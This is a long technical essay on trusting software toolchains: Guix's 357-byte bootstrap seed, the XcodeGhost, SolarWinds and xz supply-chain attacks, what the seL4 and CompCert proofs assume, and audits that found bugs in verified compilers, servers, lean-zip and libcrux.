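*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) points out that reproducible builds alone do not catch Thompson's attack, because an infected compiler can reproduce the same malicious binary every time. GNU Guix is a package manager and Linux distribution that aims to build everything from source. Like every other such system, it had to start from some ready-made binaries, called bootstrap seeds, which people must trust. These once totaled about 250 MiB, far too much for anyone to inspect.

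In 2023 Guix began building its packages from a 357-byte program called hex0. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) describes it as the root of more than 22,000 packages. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments between them, and writes each pair as one byte. The pair `58`, for example, becomes a byte that tells an x86 processor to fetch a value from a part of memory called the stack.

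Hex0's source code is a list of hexadecimal digit pairs, with a comment beside each instruction. A patient person can check all 357 pairs against the processor's manual. The GNU Guix manual argues that the binary counts as source code because the two are the same program in different notation.

Each program in the chain then builds a more capable one.

| Program | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
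| hex0 | Writing programs as hexadecimal digits, with comments |
| hex1 and hex2 | Giving names to places in a program, instead of counting bytes by hand |
| M0 | Giving names to machine instructions |
| M2-Planet | Writing programs in a small part of C |
| Mes | Running a simple C compiler written in another language, Scheme |
| tcc | Compiling most C programs |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | Building the rest of the system |

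Mes has about 5,000 lines of simple C. The chain has to pass through very old versions of GCC because the early programs handle only C, and building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 in 2013. Janneke would like maintainers of such tools to think about how others can build them from nothing.

Developers have also applied diverse double-compiling to Mes. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and got an identical Mes C compiler each time. Wheeler welcomes this as the first public use of the method he knows of apart from his own, but says it raises confidence only to a limited extent because the three versions of GCC have a lot in common.

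### What the seed leaves out

The 357-byte figure covers only the start of the chain. In 2023 Guix also needed a 25 MiB binary of Guile, a program that runs the first build steps. That is about 73,000 times the size of the seed, and a rigged Guile could tamper with whatever those steps produced. The binary that people had to trust had shrunk by nine-tenths, which is a large gain but much less than a reduction to 357 bytes would be. Janneke acknowledged this and described work on removing Guile.

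The whole chain also runs on a Linux kernel compiled in the ordinary way. A malicious kernel could change any file as a program reads or writes it, and Janneke listed the kernel as an unsolved problem.

The processor is also part of the trusted base. Wheeler discusses using diverse double-compiling on chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Tiny manufacturing defects make every chip slightly different, and contracts often forbid chip designers from seeing exactly what the factory puts on them.

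The source code also stays in the trusted base. GCC alone has millions of lines, and starting from a small seed does not make them trustworthy. The chain does force any backdoor to be somewhere a person could read it, at least above the kernel and the Guile binary.

Other projects have taken up the approach. *Trusting trust*, a post by the defence technology company Helsing, describes how the Nix package collection starts from a 256-byte hex0 seed. In February 2026, Huberdeau presented a different starting point in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*. His C compiler, pnut, can build itself and then tcc using only readable source files and a standard Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands. A few days later, he was packaging the steps so that others could repeat them.

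Guix's 357-byte seed is small enough to read. A shell is much bigger, and nobody is going to read one in binary form. But several shells exist, by different authors, and pnut works with any of them, so people can compare the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to rig bash, dash, zsh and the others so that each added the same code to the same compiler.

### Three attacks on build tools

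Self-copying compiler attacks seem to be rare outside demonstrations. Wheeler relays a story from the programmer Mike Stute, who spent 15 days trying to change a program before realising that the compiler kept putting the old behaviour back. According to Stute, a former graduate student had rigged the compiler to infect both its successors and the login program. This is one person's recollection. The best-known attacks of recent years used simpler methods.

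**XcodeGhost, 2015.** Xcode is Apple's software for writing iPhone apps. Many developers in China downloaded it from file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow, and some got a counterfeit copy that added malicious code from an extra library to every app they built. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected, and they included WeChat, according to Wheeler.

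Diverse double-compiling would have been little use against the counterfeit Xcode, because it needs the compiler's source code and Apple does not publish all of Xcode's. Checking Apple's signature on the download would have exposed the counterfeit far more easily. A reproducible build would also have exposed it, because a developer who rebuilt an app with a genuine copy of Xcode would have got a different binary, without the extra code. Outsiders would have struggled to make the same comparison, because Apple encrypts the apps in its store.

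In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, attackers broke into the company's network and put a program called SUNSPOT on the machine that built Orion, which many companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. When a build started, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

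The compiler had not been tampered with, so diverse double-compiling would have found nothing wrong with it. Building Orion again on a clean machine and comparing the two results would have exposed the backdoor, provided that the build was reproducible, and Wheeler recommends this defence. Customers could not have done this themselves because Orion's source code is secret, but Wheeler's dissertation suggests that companies could let an organisation that others trust do such checks in private. The second machine would also have to be well separated from the first, or the attackers could have infected both.

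The xz tools compress files on nearly every Linux system. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became a maintainer who could publish new versions. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could give the holder of a secret key control of some Linux machines over the internet.

The malicious machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that unpacked it and started the rest of the attack was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributors download. The attack required, among other things, a build for x86-64 processors with GCC as part of a Debian or Red Hat-style package.

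Neither method would have exposed this backdoor in normal use, because the compiler was clean and the backdoor was in the files that every tool treated as source. Anyone who rebuilt the package from the same release archive under the same conditions would have got the same backdoored library and reported a perfect match. Starting from a 357-byte seed would not have changed the result.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

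A rebuild from the public repository would have produced a clean library, because the unpacking line was not there. The difference would have been a clue, though perhaps not a strong one, since release archives of C programs routinely contain generated files that are missing from the repository. Distributors can close this gap by building from the repository, but they would still be building whatever the maintainers, including Jia Tan, put there.

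## What the proofs of seL4 and CompCert assume

Unlike a rebuild, which takes the source code as given, a proof of correctness covers what the code does. The two best-known verified components are seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. People who know each proof well have written down its assumptions.

### seL4's list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the few jobs that need full privileges, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The team finished the main proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, by removing the last "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines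 of proof for 8,500 lines of C. With later additions, the proofs now run to well over a million lines.

The main seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows. Further proofs show that, on a properly configured system, a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must hold for these results to apply to a real machine. Two of these assumptions concern code in the kernel itself. About 340 lines of ARM assembly handle kernel entry and exit and control the hardware directly. About 1,200 lines of boot code set the kernel up, and the proof begins only after they finish. Together they make up about one-seventh of the kernel's 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

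The assembly code also has to manage the cache and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). For speed, the processor keeps copies of recently used data in the cache and of recent address translations, which tell it where each program's memory is, in the TLB. If the kernel takes a block of memory from one program and gives it to another, but the old translation stays in the TLB, the first program can still read the block. The proof leaves out the cache and the TLB, and assumes that the assembly code clears them when it should.

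Address translation causes a subtler problem, because the kernel's own memory accesses pass through it. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the team justified this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. Isabelle/HOL cannot check whether the set is complete, so the team writes that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

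Some devices, such as network cards, write to memory directly, without going through the processor. A faulty driver could therefore make a network card overwrite the kernel with an incoming packet. The seL4 proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, so the team says that anyone using them must also verify their drivers. Many chips have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions of the kernel accounts for it.

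The proof that seL4 does not leak secrets assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The seL4 team knows this assumption is false because the model leaves out timing. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model.

The remaining assumptions are that the hardware works as the model predicts, that the underlying logic is consistent, and that Isabelle/HOL checked this proof correctly. The team considers the last two very unlikely to fail and advises anyone worried about the proof to examine the other assumptions first.

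### Checking gcc's output instead of trusting gcc

gcc was on the list until 2013. Bugs in gcc were only part of the concern. The C standard leaves many details open, and kernel programmers sometimes break its rules on purpose, so gcc could read a line of C differently from the way the proof reads it.

The seL4 team tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, but Sewell, Myreen and Klein explain in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* that CompCert has its own model of C, in a different proof assistant, and that reconciling it with seL4's model would have been hard. They kept gcc and used translation validation, which checks one compiler output against its source instead of proving the compiler correct for all inputs.

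Their method has four steps:

1. A parser turns the C source into a mathematical description in Isabelle/HOL. This is the same description that the original seL4 proof is about.
2. A decompiler turns the binary's machine instructions into mathematical functions. It works in another proof assistant, HOL4, and proves that each function matches the instructions, according to a detailed model of ARM processors from Cambridge.
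3. Tools convert both descriptions into graphs of very simple steps, such as "add these two numbers" or "go to step 8 if this is zero".
4. Automatic solvers try to prove, for each function, that the two graphs always give the same result.

The paper's simplest example is a C function that returns `(i + j) / 2`, the average of two whole numbers. gcc turns it into three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit, and return. The solver has to show that dividing by two and shifting by one bit give the same result for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. It does this by searching for a pair where the results differ and proving that none exists, without trying the pairs one by one.

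The C function is wrong for large inputs because a sum that does not fit in 32 bits wraps around to a small number. Translation validation would still accept the binary because the binary has the same error, which only a proof about the C code would reveal.

Loops are harder to check because a graph with a loop has no fixed number of steps. If a loop runs four times, gcc may replace it with four copies of its body. The tool then uses a solver to prove that the C version never reaches the start of the loop a fifth time, so it can treat the C version as four copies too. For longer loops, it searches for a point in each version where the two correspond, and proves by induction that they continue to correspond.

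The solvers are Z3 and SONOLAR, which decide whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. The tool gives Z3 two seconds and passes the problem to SONOLAR if Z3 does not finish. The team ran the method on two versions of the kernel, compiled with gcc at optimisation levels 1 and 2. Level 2 produces faster code.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
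| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Proof abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the method covered every function that the original proof covered. Of the 26 other functions, 21 control the hardware directly, 3 belong to the start-up code and 2 to an optional shortcut for speed. Staying at level 1 makes the kernel's operations 15 to 20% slower. The team also had to change the kernel's source in a few places, for instance to remove unused gaps in data structures, which the method could not handle.

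Sewell and colleagues found no real errors in gcc's output, only small mismatches between how gcc and the proof interpret C. They no longer needed to trust the parser from step 1, because if the parser misread a line that gcc read correctly, the two graphs would differ and the proof would fail. gcc does not need to follow the C standard, as long as gcc and the proof give this program the same meaning.

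### What replaced the compiler

The method adds the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR to the trusted base, along with an unverified program that converts the decompiled functions into graphs. In *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, Sewell (2014) tried to remove the need to trust the solvers by repeating their reasoning inside Isabelle/HOL, but left the example proof unfinished. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the solvers give less assurance than the two proof assistants.

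Z3 is itself a large program, so the trusted base may not be much smaller. But a gcc mistranslation now breaks the guarantee only if the tools also accept it. For accidental mistakes, the small chance that gcc mistranslates a function is multiplied by the small chance that the tools miss the error, as happens when people check one compiler against another.

Whether the proof removes gcc from the trusted base also depends on the processor. In 2021 the team extended the method to RISC-V, the first 64-bit design it covered, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021). Yet in May 2026 the seL4 Foundation's table of verified configurations listed binary correctness for only one version, for the 32-bit ARM board Sabre Lite. For 64-bit Arm chips and for x86, the kind in most PCs, gcc is still in the trusted base.

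All the finished proofs cover only single-core kernels. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multi-core work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

### What CompCert's proof covers

CompCert's proof covers the compiler itself, so it applies to every program CompCert compiles. It shows that if CompCert accepts a C program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, then the assembly code behaves as the source specifies. The project's website describes this as "ruling out all risks of miscompilation".

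In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) looked for places where the compiler could still produce wrong code. They also analysed two extended versions, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimisations and support for another processor. In CompCert, only some of the steps from a C file to a running program are verified.

| Stage | What people rely on |
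|---|---|
| Reading the C text | Mostly unverified code, although much of the parser has a proof |
| Translating and optimising | The proof in Coq |
| Expanding and printing the assembly code | Unverified code, written by hand |
| Assembling and linking | An ordinary toolchain, such as gcc's |

CompCert's proof depends on the proof assistant Coq being correct. Coq's users write proofs with tactics, small programs that fill in the tedious steps. The tactics don't have to be trusted, because Coq's kernel checks the proofs they produce. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally run into one, prove something false and fail to notice.

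Coq is also a programming language, and most of CompCert is written in it. To get a program that runs at a practical speed, the developers use Coq's extractor, which removes the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml, a general-purpose programming language. The OCaml compiler then compiles this code into a binary. The extractor and the OCaml compiler are therefore part of the trusted base.

The extractor sometimes has to switch off one of OCaml's safety checks, because Coq allows some constructions that OCaml's rules would reject. An extractor error in that code could in theory corrupt the running compiler's data. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that would make CompCert produce wrong code.

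### A value proved true that comes out false

Some parts of CompCert, such as the code that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, are written in OCaml rather than Coq. To use this code from Coq, a developer writes an axiom, a statement that Coq accepts without proof. For example, the developer might declare that there is a function *f* that takes no real input and returns a whole number. The developer then tells the extractor which OCaml code to use for *f*.

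Monniaux and Boulmé give an example where this goes wrong. Their *f* is a counter that adds one to a stored number each time it runs and returns the result. They define *z* as the answer to "is *f*'s result equal to *f*'s result?", which calls *f* twice.

| | In Coq's logic | When the OCaml program runs |
|---|---|---|
| First call to *f* | some number *n* | 1 |
| Second call to *f* | the same number *n* | 2 |
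| *z* | true, with a proof | false |

A Coq function always gives the same output for the same input, so Coq proves in one line that *z* is true. An OCaml function can keep state between calls, which the axiom doesn't mention. The fault is in the handwritten connection between Coq and OCaml, not in the proof kernel or the extractor.

Axioms can also make the logic inconsistent. Suppose a developer wants to declare a natural number smaller than 10 as an axiom but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is smaller than 0, so the axiom is contradictory and Coq can prove any statement from it. The developer can guard against this by first proving that a number satisfying the axiom exists.

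CompCert avoids the worst of these traps. Its developers never use an axiom to state what outside code does. They assume that the code that assigns registers may produce wrong assignments, and a check can reject them. The counter problem could still arise if CompCert called the same outside code twice with the same input, got two different results and relied on their being equal. Monniaux and Boulmé find that unlikely but say it is not obviously impossible.

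CompCert-KVX has a better safeguard that labels some outside functions as ones that *may* return a given value. Coq then cannot prove that two calls return the same value, so the proof that *z* is true fails. But any code that calls such a function needs the label too, so using the label everywhere would mean rewriting much of CompCert.

### The two ends of the compiler

CompCert's proof starts from a formal model of C. Both the model and the code that reads the source have to match what programmers think C means. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a program with a three-byte array `t`. Inside a function, the program declares a new four-byte `t` and, on the same line, another array as large as `t`. Under the C standard, that other array should have four bytes, but CompCert once gave it three because it used the size of the old `t`.

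CompCert's model also assumes that memory never runs out. A C program requests memory by calling `malloc`, which can fail, so careful programmers check whether it did. In the model `malloc` always succeeds, so a future optimisation could delete that check, with a complete proof that deleting it changes nothing. No current optimisation does this, as far as the two authors know.

At the other end, the verified part of CompCert stops before the assembly text is written. It produces a list of instructions, some of which are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", that each stand for several real instructions. Unverified OCaml code expands these and prints the result. In one version of CompCert, the printer wrote "and" where the list had "nand", the opposite operation. Programs rarely use "nand", so nobody noticed until developers compiled randomly generated programs.

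A harder problem is that a person has to keep the Coq description of each pseudo-instruction consistent with the OCaml code that expands the pseudo-instruction. The description should name every register that the real instructions overwrite. On several processors, some descriptions left out the register that holds the return address, where the program continues when the current function ends.

This did no harm, because CompCert saved the return address at the start of each function and restored it at the end. But a function that calls no others does not usually need to do that, and many compilers skip it to save time. If someone had added this optimisation for those processors, they could have proved it correct for CompCert's model of the processor, which differed slightly from the real one. On the real processor, a function that copied a block of memory could then have lost its return address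 and continued somewhere else in the program.

After CompCert prints its assembly code, another toolchain assembles and links it, so programs such as gcc's assembler are also part of the trusted base. The company that sells CompCert also sells Valex, which checks the final binary against CompCert's output for some processors.

### Is a short list enough?

The seL4 team writes that "assumptions are not limitations or problems." It regards its list of them as an achievement because people who want to trust the system can examine small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code.

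This is convincing for the 340 lines of assembly, which a specialist can read and the team reviews thoroughly by hand. It is less convincing for the assumption that the hardware works correctly, because that one item covers a whole processor, which no user can inspect. The trusted base can therefore be large even when the list of assumptions is short.

People have nevertheless used these assumptions to decide which code to check. In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced release 17.0.0, which followed an audit of the code that the proofs leave out and fixed faults in unverified configurations.

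Monniaux and Boulmé concluded that CompCert's trusted base "may however not be as small as we may naively expect". They also think that small size is a poor guide to safety. Some researchers want to generate machine code directly from the proof assistant, so that nobody has to trust the extractor and the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé are not sure this would help, because a new code generator would have to correctly describe the processor's instructions and the conventions for calls between separately compiled pieces of code. These details are hard to get right, and testing catches the mistakes. Many people test the OCaml compiler by using it every day, while only a few projects would use the new generator.

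They notice a related oddity in how CompCert treats division. CompCert's developers trust the processor's division instruction or, if it has none and the program calls a standard library to divide, the library. But if CompCert itself builds division out of simpler instructions, someone has to prove the method correct. They defend this arrangement because the chip and the library have probably been tested far more.

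Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. At two per thousand, a new code generator of 2,000 lines would have four bugs. For a compiler of 300,000 lines to have as few, heavy use would have to reduce its bugs to one per 75,000 lines, a rate 150 times lower. Few large programs are that clean. But a given program uses only some of a compiler's features, mostly the common ones, where other users have already found the mistakes. The bugs that matter are the ones the program triggers, and it could easily trigger fewer in the large compiler.

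CompCert's history supports the argument. The faults that Monniaux and Boulmé describe were mostly in the hand-written code that expands and prints assembly, especially in rarely used cases. They found none that came from the extractor or the axioms, although academics have worked hard to eliminate both.

CompCert may be the only major user of Coq's extractor, so the extractor has had little of the testing through use that is a reason to trust OCaml. Ordinary use also mainly reveals mistakes that ordinary users run into, so it offers little protection against a backdoor like the one in xz, which only works for someone with the attacker's key.

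### A gate on a kernel outside the proof

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, built a gate that decides which web requests may reach a protected system. Commercial firewalls have repeatedly had bugs in this kind of code, for example because two parts of the software read the same web address differently.

The gate puts everything its decision depends on into a 75-byte block, which contains the user's role and permissions, a count of the user's recent requests, up to eight rules, and the request itself. A tool called EverParse generates C code that accepts or rejects the block, and uses Z3 to prove that the code follows a 245-line specification. If an administrator changes a rule, only the bytes change, so the proof still holds. The researchers also proved by hand that the gate accepts a request exactly when the rules allow it.

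They list nine assumptions. Six apply to the gate on any computer and cover EverParse, Z3, the C compiler, and a short piece of hand-written code that copies the data into the block. If that code put a value in the wrong place, the gate would make a correct decision about the wrong data.

The other three concern seL4, which the researchers use to make sure that every request passes through the gate and that the system's unverified programs, including the login component and the network card driver, cannot tamper with it. The last of the nine entries covers the kernel's unverified parts, and beside it the researchers write, "The version deployed here is not the fully verified seL4 configuration."

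Choosing the verified configuration for the system's type of processor would not have closed the gap. The system was built for x86, and for 64-bit x86 the seL4 Foundation lists only the proof that the C code follows its specification. The gate's protection depends on the proof that one program cannot alter another's data, which does not cover x86. The network card also writes directly to memory, and seL4's list of assumptions requires a verified driver for such a device.

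None of this affects the proof about the gate's own decisions, but it does affect the claim in the paper's abstract that seL4 stops unverified components from corrupting the gate. For this system, that claim rests on testing and review. The researchers ran seven tests of the complete system on a simulated computer, and all passed.

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk for seL4 users, June Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel. Iammongkol and colleagues report in the last row of a table whether the kernel they used was verified.

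## Where bugs were found in verified software, 2011 to 2026

Since 2011, several groups have tested verified compilers, servers and cryptographic libraries, or read them line by line. They have found very few bugs in code that a finished proof covers. Most of the bugs were in the parts that connect this code to the network, the disk or the processor, and some were in the specifications and the proof tools.

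### Random programs for eleven compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares their output. Every program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables, so a single wrong value will usually change the output. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

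The comparison is fair only if each program has exactly one correct meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, and lets the compiler choose between several results for another 52. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it, tracking what every pointer may point to, and discards pieces that would break this requirement.

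The vote could also fail if several compilers made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson had found shared failures, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong result. This is encouraging for Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which depends on the same kind of independence, though Csmith finds only accidental bugs.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers rated 25 of those 79 serious enough to hold up a release. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, making it return true. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off, the usual advice to people who distrust their compiler.

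CompCert, the compiler with a proof, was one of the 11.

| Part of CompCert | Bugs found | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that reads the C source | 6 | CompCert silently produced wrong code |
| Model of the PowerPC processor | 2 | CompCert produced an instruction that does not exist |
| Various | A handful | CompCert crashed |
| Verified optimisation steps | 0 | |

One of the six bugs affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the expression should always be true. CompCert 1.6 made it false, which is the result if −1 is read as the unsigned integer 4,294,967,295.

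The PowerPC bugs came from CompCert's model of the processor. When a function starts, it reserves memory with an instruction that stores the size in a signed 16-bit field. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes, which does not fit, but its model had no limit on the size, so the proof still succeeded. The assembler rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected, so the bugs did not produce a wrong program.

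CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused some of the bugs. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none.

Csmith's makers tuned it to find bugs in the middle part of a compiler, where the optimisations are. CompCert's proof covers that part, so the zero in the table is strong evidence. The evidence is weaker for features that Csmith's programs never used, including floating-point numbers, strings, recursion and dynamically allocated memory. John Regehr, one of Csmith's four makers, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether the formal models of C and the x86 processor are right.

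### Sixteen bugs in three verified servers

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, each built by a different research team. The systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, so that a service survives when one of them fails. The protocols that keep the copies in agreement are hard to program correctly.

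Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications and wrote a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many unusual inputs or events. Their fuzzer reordered and duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made operating system calls fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
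| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interface code connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. In each system it was a few hundred lines long, and the proofs depended on assumptions about the world outside. Verdi was built on the assumption that a client's request always arrives in one piece, so a request that came in two pieces crashed the server. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's protocol needed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite newer data with older data.

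One of Verdi's interface bugs was actually in code generated from the verified part. A function that lists the entries another server has missed calls itself once per entry, using a little more memory each time. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof that it returns the right list was still valid, because the logic doesn't model running out of memory. CompCert's model of `malloc` doesn't either.

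The IronFleet specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Networks can deliver a packet twice, so a client's request to add 1 to a counter may arrive twice. IronFleet's code handled duplicates correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not think their specification had to cover it, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

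The bugs in IronFleet's tools could have hidden any other bug. The developers had packaged Z3, the solver that did the proving, with libraries for the wrong type of processor, so it crashed on startup. NuBuild, the program that managed the verification, read a line reporting zero errors, stopped just before the message that the prover had died, and built the program as if it were verified. On a machine with this fault, even a program that claimed something plainly false would pass.

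The fault was in a few lines of code that read another program's output, not in the logic. People rarely think of such code as part of a proof. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the verifier a false statement before each important build to check that the verifier rejects it. This takes seconds and would have exposed the fault.

The study lasted more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol bugs, which found none in the verified systems. For comparison, a one-year sample of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs contained 555 bugs, of which 230 were in storage, 160 in management tools and 12 in the protocol. This is modest evidence in favour of verification, because protocol bugs were only about 2% of the total. The verified systems were research prototypes that lacked many of the storage and management features, so the proofs prevented the most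 difficult kind of bug rather than the most common.

Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other methods using the same resources. The study does not allow that comparison. Its finding that bugs gather in the interface code also needs care, because Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware from their search.

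### An overflow underneath lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file compression library. Ten AI agents had written the library and its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of the main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip's proofs also cover the compression format.

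Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, with tools that report any misuse of memory, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory error in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside it.

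The more serious one was in the Lean runtime, a body of C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + *n* bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. Computers of this kind count up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + *n* = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, although the program believes it has room for 2⁶⁴ − 1, and whatever it reads from the file beyond that runs into other data. A ZIP file of 156 bytes that falsely claims to contain an enormous file was enough to trigger this. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was waiting for approval when Gopinathan wrote.

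The other bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, the part that reads the table of contents in a ZIP file. The parser tried to reserve as much memory as the file specified, without checking the size, which crashed the program. None of lean-zip's theorems covered the parser.

The verified code did very well, but the proofs may not be the only reason. Lean's rules already prevent most memory errors in any program written in it, and the agent attributed the result to Lean's type system. The tools also looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. The overflow is more worrying because it was in the Lean runtime, which no theorem about lean-zip could have covered. Even a proof of every line of the library, parser included, would not have revealed that the runtime could allocate 23 bytes instead of the amount requested.

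### libcrux and the audit of 2026

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software, makes a cryptographic library called libcrux. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. Cryspen had advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026).

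In November 2025 a user reported that libcrux gave wrong results on some Arm processors. For speed, libcrux uses special instructions that only some processors have, and on the others it runs ordinary fallback code that is supposed to do the same thing. The fallback for one instruction was wrong. Cryspen's chief scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, had written it and tested it only on newer machines, which have the instruction and so never run the fallback.

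Weeks earlier, Cryspen had published tests of this kind of code. Rust's standard library contains a function for each special instruction, and Bhargavan, Buyse and Mishra (2025), in *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library*, argue that this library belongs in the trusted base as much as the compiler does. They wrote their own versions of 565 of these functions from Intel's and Arm's manuals, compared the results, and found that two of Rust's functions were wrong. Both shift data by a given number of bytes, and a shift of 16 bytes or more should leave only zeros. Rust's versions used the remainder after dividing the shift by 16, so a shift of 20 bytes became a shift of 4. The tests did not cover the faulty fallback, which was in Cryspen's own code.

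Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the security firm Symbolic Software, then audited libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities, of which 9 were in code that had no proofs. Some of these were serious:

- hpke-rs numbers its messages with a counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption is safe only if no number repeats, and with a common cipher an attacker who sees a repeat can forge messages.
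- A missing check let an attacker send a specially chosen public key that made the secret shared by the two sides equal to zero, and therefore predictable.
- Versions of the code for different processors disagreed about the order of bytes, and this made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal.

The other four bugs were in the part that Cryspen described as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains three of them. All three concern ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers.

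To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits, and later expands a short number *y* to roughly its original size by rounding 3329 · *y* / 2*ᵈ* to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down does this by adding half of the divisor first:

(3329 · *y* + 2*ᵈ*⁻¹) / 2*ᵈ*, rounded down.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2*ᵈ*⁻¹. The constant 1,664 is correct for the opposite operation, shortening, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone had apparently reused it. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

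The specification disagrees with the standard on every input when *d* is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When *d* is 11, the largest value ML-KEM uses, they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The extra amount is then 1,664 − 1,024 = 640, which is less than the divisor, 2,048, so rounding down often hides it. Symbolic Software's claim that they disagree on every input is therefore wrong for *d* = 11.

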